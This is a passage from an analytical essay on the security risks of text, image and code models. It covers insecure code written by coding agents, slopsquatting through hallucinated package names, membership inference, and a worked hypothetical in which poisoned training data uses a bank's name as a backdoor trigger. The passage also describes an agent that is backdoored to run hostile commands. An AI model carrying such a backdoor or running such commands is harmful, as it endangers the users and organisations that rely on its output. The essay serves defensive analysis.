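$$p(x \mid \text{label}) - p(x \mid \text{no label})$$

The researchers ran the tests on the difference between the probabilities a model gives part of a picture with and without the label, instead of on the ordinary token probabilities. For example, if the probability is 0.9 with the label and 0.3 without it, the difference is 0.6. Using this difference raised detection in VAR-d30 to 94.57%. Several of the tests could not run on MAR because it does not output token probabilities.

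The same study measured how many pictures someone needs to show that a model was trained on a whole collection, such as a photographer's portfolio. Combining the evidence from four pictures was enough for VAR-d30, while diffusion models of similar quality required at least 200. Defenses also did not transfer well between models. Adding random noise to the output gave MAR more protection with little loss of picture quality, but VAR and RAR lost a lot of quality.

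The second premise therefore holds for text and code. The general ideas also carry over to image generators, but attackers have to rebuild the methods for each design.

### Insecure code without an attacker

People read generated text and look at generated images, but computers run generated code, including any flaws in it. A code model can therefore put its users at risk even if nobody has attacked the model. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs, and about 40% contained weaknesses from a standard list of the most dangerous ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, notes that Pearce's team built its prompts around high-risk weaknesses, so 40% is not the rate for everyday programming. In early 2024 Ji and colleagues gave five models 67 similar prompts, and almost half of the programs they produced contained bugs.

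Newer models still make such mistakes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked and then replayed a known attack on it. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 produced working and secure code most often, but for only 25.1% of the tasks.

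In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files from an archive. It compiled the code, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a default setting that lets the contents of an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer setting.

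Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on 119 shorter tasks, 100 times each. They measured

$$\text{gap} = \text{share of programs that work} - \text{share that work and are secure}$$

For the newest large model from each of seven developers, the gap ranged from 0.13 (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 0.28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Every developer's newest model wrote more secure code than that developer's first, but some brought back old mistakes. In one search task, earlier models wrote code that looked for the user's exact text. The newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the text as a pattern, which lets an attacker tie up the computer by submitting a very complicated pattern.

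GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 13 percentage points on the short tasks and 64 on Wu and colleagues' tasks, so neither figure is a general rate of insecure code. Wu and colleagues deliberately favored difficult vulnerabilities, and every task came from software in which people had already made the mistake. The original programmers would have scored zero on security, so the 25.1% doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

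Asking for secure code helps some models much more than others. One added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% and two other models' scores by more than 15 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1 points. *SecureForge* (2026) also reports that leading models write insecure code even when specifically asked not to.

Memorization causes some of these flaws. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability. A chatbot that reproduces a novel mainly harms the author, but a code model that reproduces a vulnerable function can also make the user's program insecure.

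### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages, or ready-made software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can query models to collect these invented names, then register one and upload malicious code under it. Anyone who later follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. The attacker changes what the model's output refers to without altering the model or its input, so slopsquatting is neither poisoning nor output manipulation.

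In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues checked the packages named in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same kinds of programming question to five newer models and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, including for the one open model.

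All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products, although the registries block some names. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160, and registration is free.

So far, few people seem to have taken advantage of this. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of 104 was accidentally public during that time, but only one of its names was among the 25. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

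Checking that a package exists does not solve the problem. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged belonged to existing, low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The risk is greater when an agent installs packages by itself. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

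### Do programmers trust the code too much?

In a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, students with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than students without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In a survey from the same year, 76% of 537 technology workers and managers said AI-generated code was more secure than human-written code. But Ji and colleagues also cite studies in which people with assistants were not significantly more likely to write insecure code.

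The survey measured opinions, not what people did with the code. The experiments are better evidence, but they tested assistants that made suggestions while someone wrote a program. A coding agent can write thousands of lines while its user does something else. Wu and colleagues describe users who check whether the software works and rarely look at the code. For these users, whether they examine the code at all matters more than how accurately they judge it.

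None of this shows that people trust code more than prose or pictures. Readers believe false answers from chatbots too, and nobody seems to have tested the same people on all three. One difference is that readers can check a claim about a familiar subject against what they know, while someone who can't program can't judge the code directly.

### Text that acts and pictures that expose

Any text model with tools can act, which weakens the contrast between reading text and running code. An AI office assistant that can send email, for example, may leak a file without writing any code. Zhang and colleagues argue that defenses designed for models that only produce content don't fully carry over to models that use tools. They cite an attack that used the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service, to extract data from private channels.

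This objection is correct about agents, because the harm depends on what the surrounding software does with the output. An email agent therefore has more in common with a coding agent than with a chatbot that only answers questions. But an email agent stops acting when someone turns it off, while a program written by a code model may run for years on the computers of people who have never used the model.

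Harm from images can be even harder to reverse, because a person can't replace their face. Zhang and colleagues describe how fake intimate pictures can return in altered form after a website removes them, and how victims may have to prove that the pictures are false. In those cases, someone is misusing a generator, not attacking it. If an attacker extracts a real private photograph from a generator, the person in it can't truthfully say that it is fake.

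The third premise is therefore false, although code is not the most harmful in every respect. An insecure program can give a stranger control of a computer, but a leaked photograph can cause lasting distress.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check code by running it, but nobody can check an essay or a picture that way. Most tests check that a program does what it should, so they can miss security flaws, which usually let the program do something else that it shouldn't. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that these flaws often occur in programs that work correctly. For example, a bank's website may correctly show customers their own statements but also show them other customers' statements.

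Automatic scanners look for known insecure patterns and miss many flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of code written by Copilot in which a scanner found the weakness in question in 18.46% of samples, while human reviewers found it in 73.84%.

A mathematical proof can cover far more cases than a set of tests. Ji and colleagues used a tool that searches for any input that would make a program break a safety rule. If the search covers every input up to a set size and finds none, the program can't break the rule on any of them. Larger proofs can take far more work. Proving the core of one operating system correct took 20 person-years.

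A proof applies only to a property that someone has stated. A developer can state a general rule that a program must never read beyond the memory it has reserved. But each company decides which customer details a page may show, and someone has to write that rule down before anyone can prove that a program follows it. Agents also have trouble with this kind of rule. In Wu and colleagues' tests, they produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors, but in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the program could reveal private information.

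Testing for a backdoor is a similar problem for text, image and code models. If the trigger appears in one out of 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. With code, a proof about the finished program can still catch a flaw inserted by a backdoor, as long as the stated property rules out that flaw. But the proof can't stop a backdoored agent from running a hostile command while it writes the program.

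Ordinary mistakes also make planted ones harder to recognize. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for 20% of a company's tasks and a poisoned one does so for 30%. An investigator would need to examine about 300 programs from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation.

The fourth premise is therefore also wrong. Specialists have better tools for checking code than for checking prose or pictures, but an ordinary user is less likely to notice a security flaw in code than to notice that a generator drew a cat when asked for a dog.

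### One attacker, three models

Suppose an attacker wants to hurt a small bank and successfully poisons the training data of a text model, an image generator and a code model. The trigger is the bank's name, which customers and employees will type anyway. The text model then claims that the bank is about to collapse, and the image generator draws its branches boarded up. The code model leaves a permission check out of the bank's software, so any customer can open another customer's statements. Nobody has run this experiment, so the entries below are estimates.

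| | Text model | Image generator | Code model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who notices first | A customer or employee who asks about the bank | Someone who knows what the branches look like | A security tester or a thief |
| How soon | Within days | Within days or weeks | Perhaps after months or years |
| What the developer can do quickly | Correct or block answers about the bank | Block requests that name the bank | Warn the bank and withdraw the model |
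| What nobody can undo | Decisions that customers made because of the rumor | Copies of the pictures that people have kept | The theft of statements |

All three models have the same trigger, so the difference in delay comes from their outputs. Anyone who knows the bank is sound can recognize the false claim, but people can notice the missing access check only when someone tries to open a stranger's statement. Even then, the bank may blame its own programmers. Clean models also make this mistake. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents produced working and secure code in only 18.3% of attempts at tasks involving access control. The developer of the code model may therefore never learn about the poisoning.

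Once the bank finds the flaw, restoring one check may take an hour. Finding every other program with the same flaw takes longer, and by then coding agents may have copied it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that, in real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. Retraining the model removes the original cause but doesn't repair the programs it has already written. If the bank publishes some of that code, a later model may learn the flaw from it.

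If the trigger were a meaningless string instead of the bank's name, the false claims and pictures of boarded-up branches would also stay hidden until the attacker got the string into someone's prompt. The planted action also affects how easily the bank could detect the attack. A coding agent that ran a hostile command could do damage within seconds, but its connection to an unknown server might alert the bank's security team the same day. The missing permission check would leave no such sign, because the software would treat every request for a stranger's statement as legitimate.
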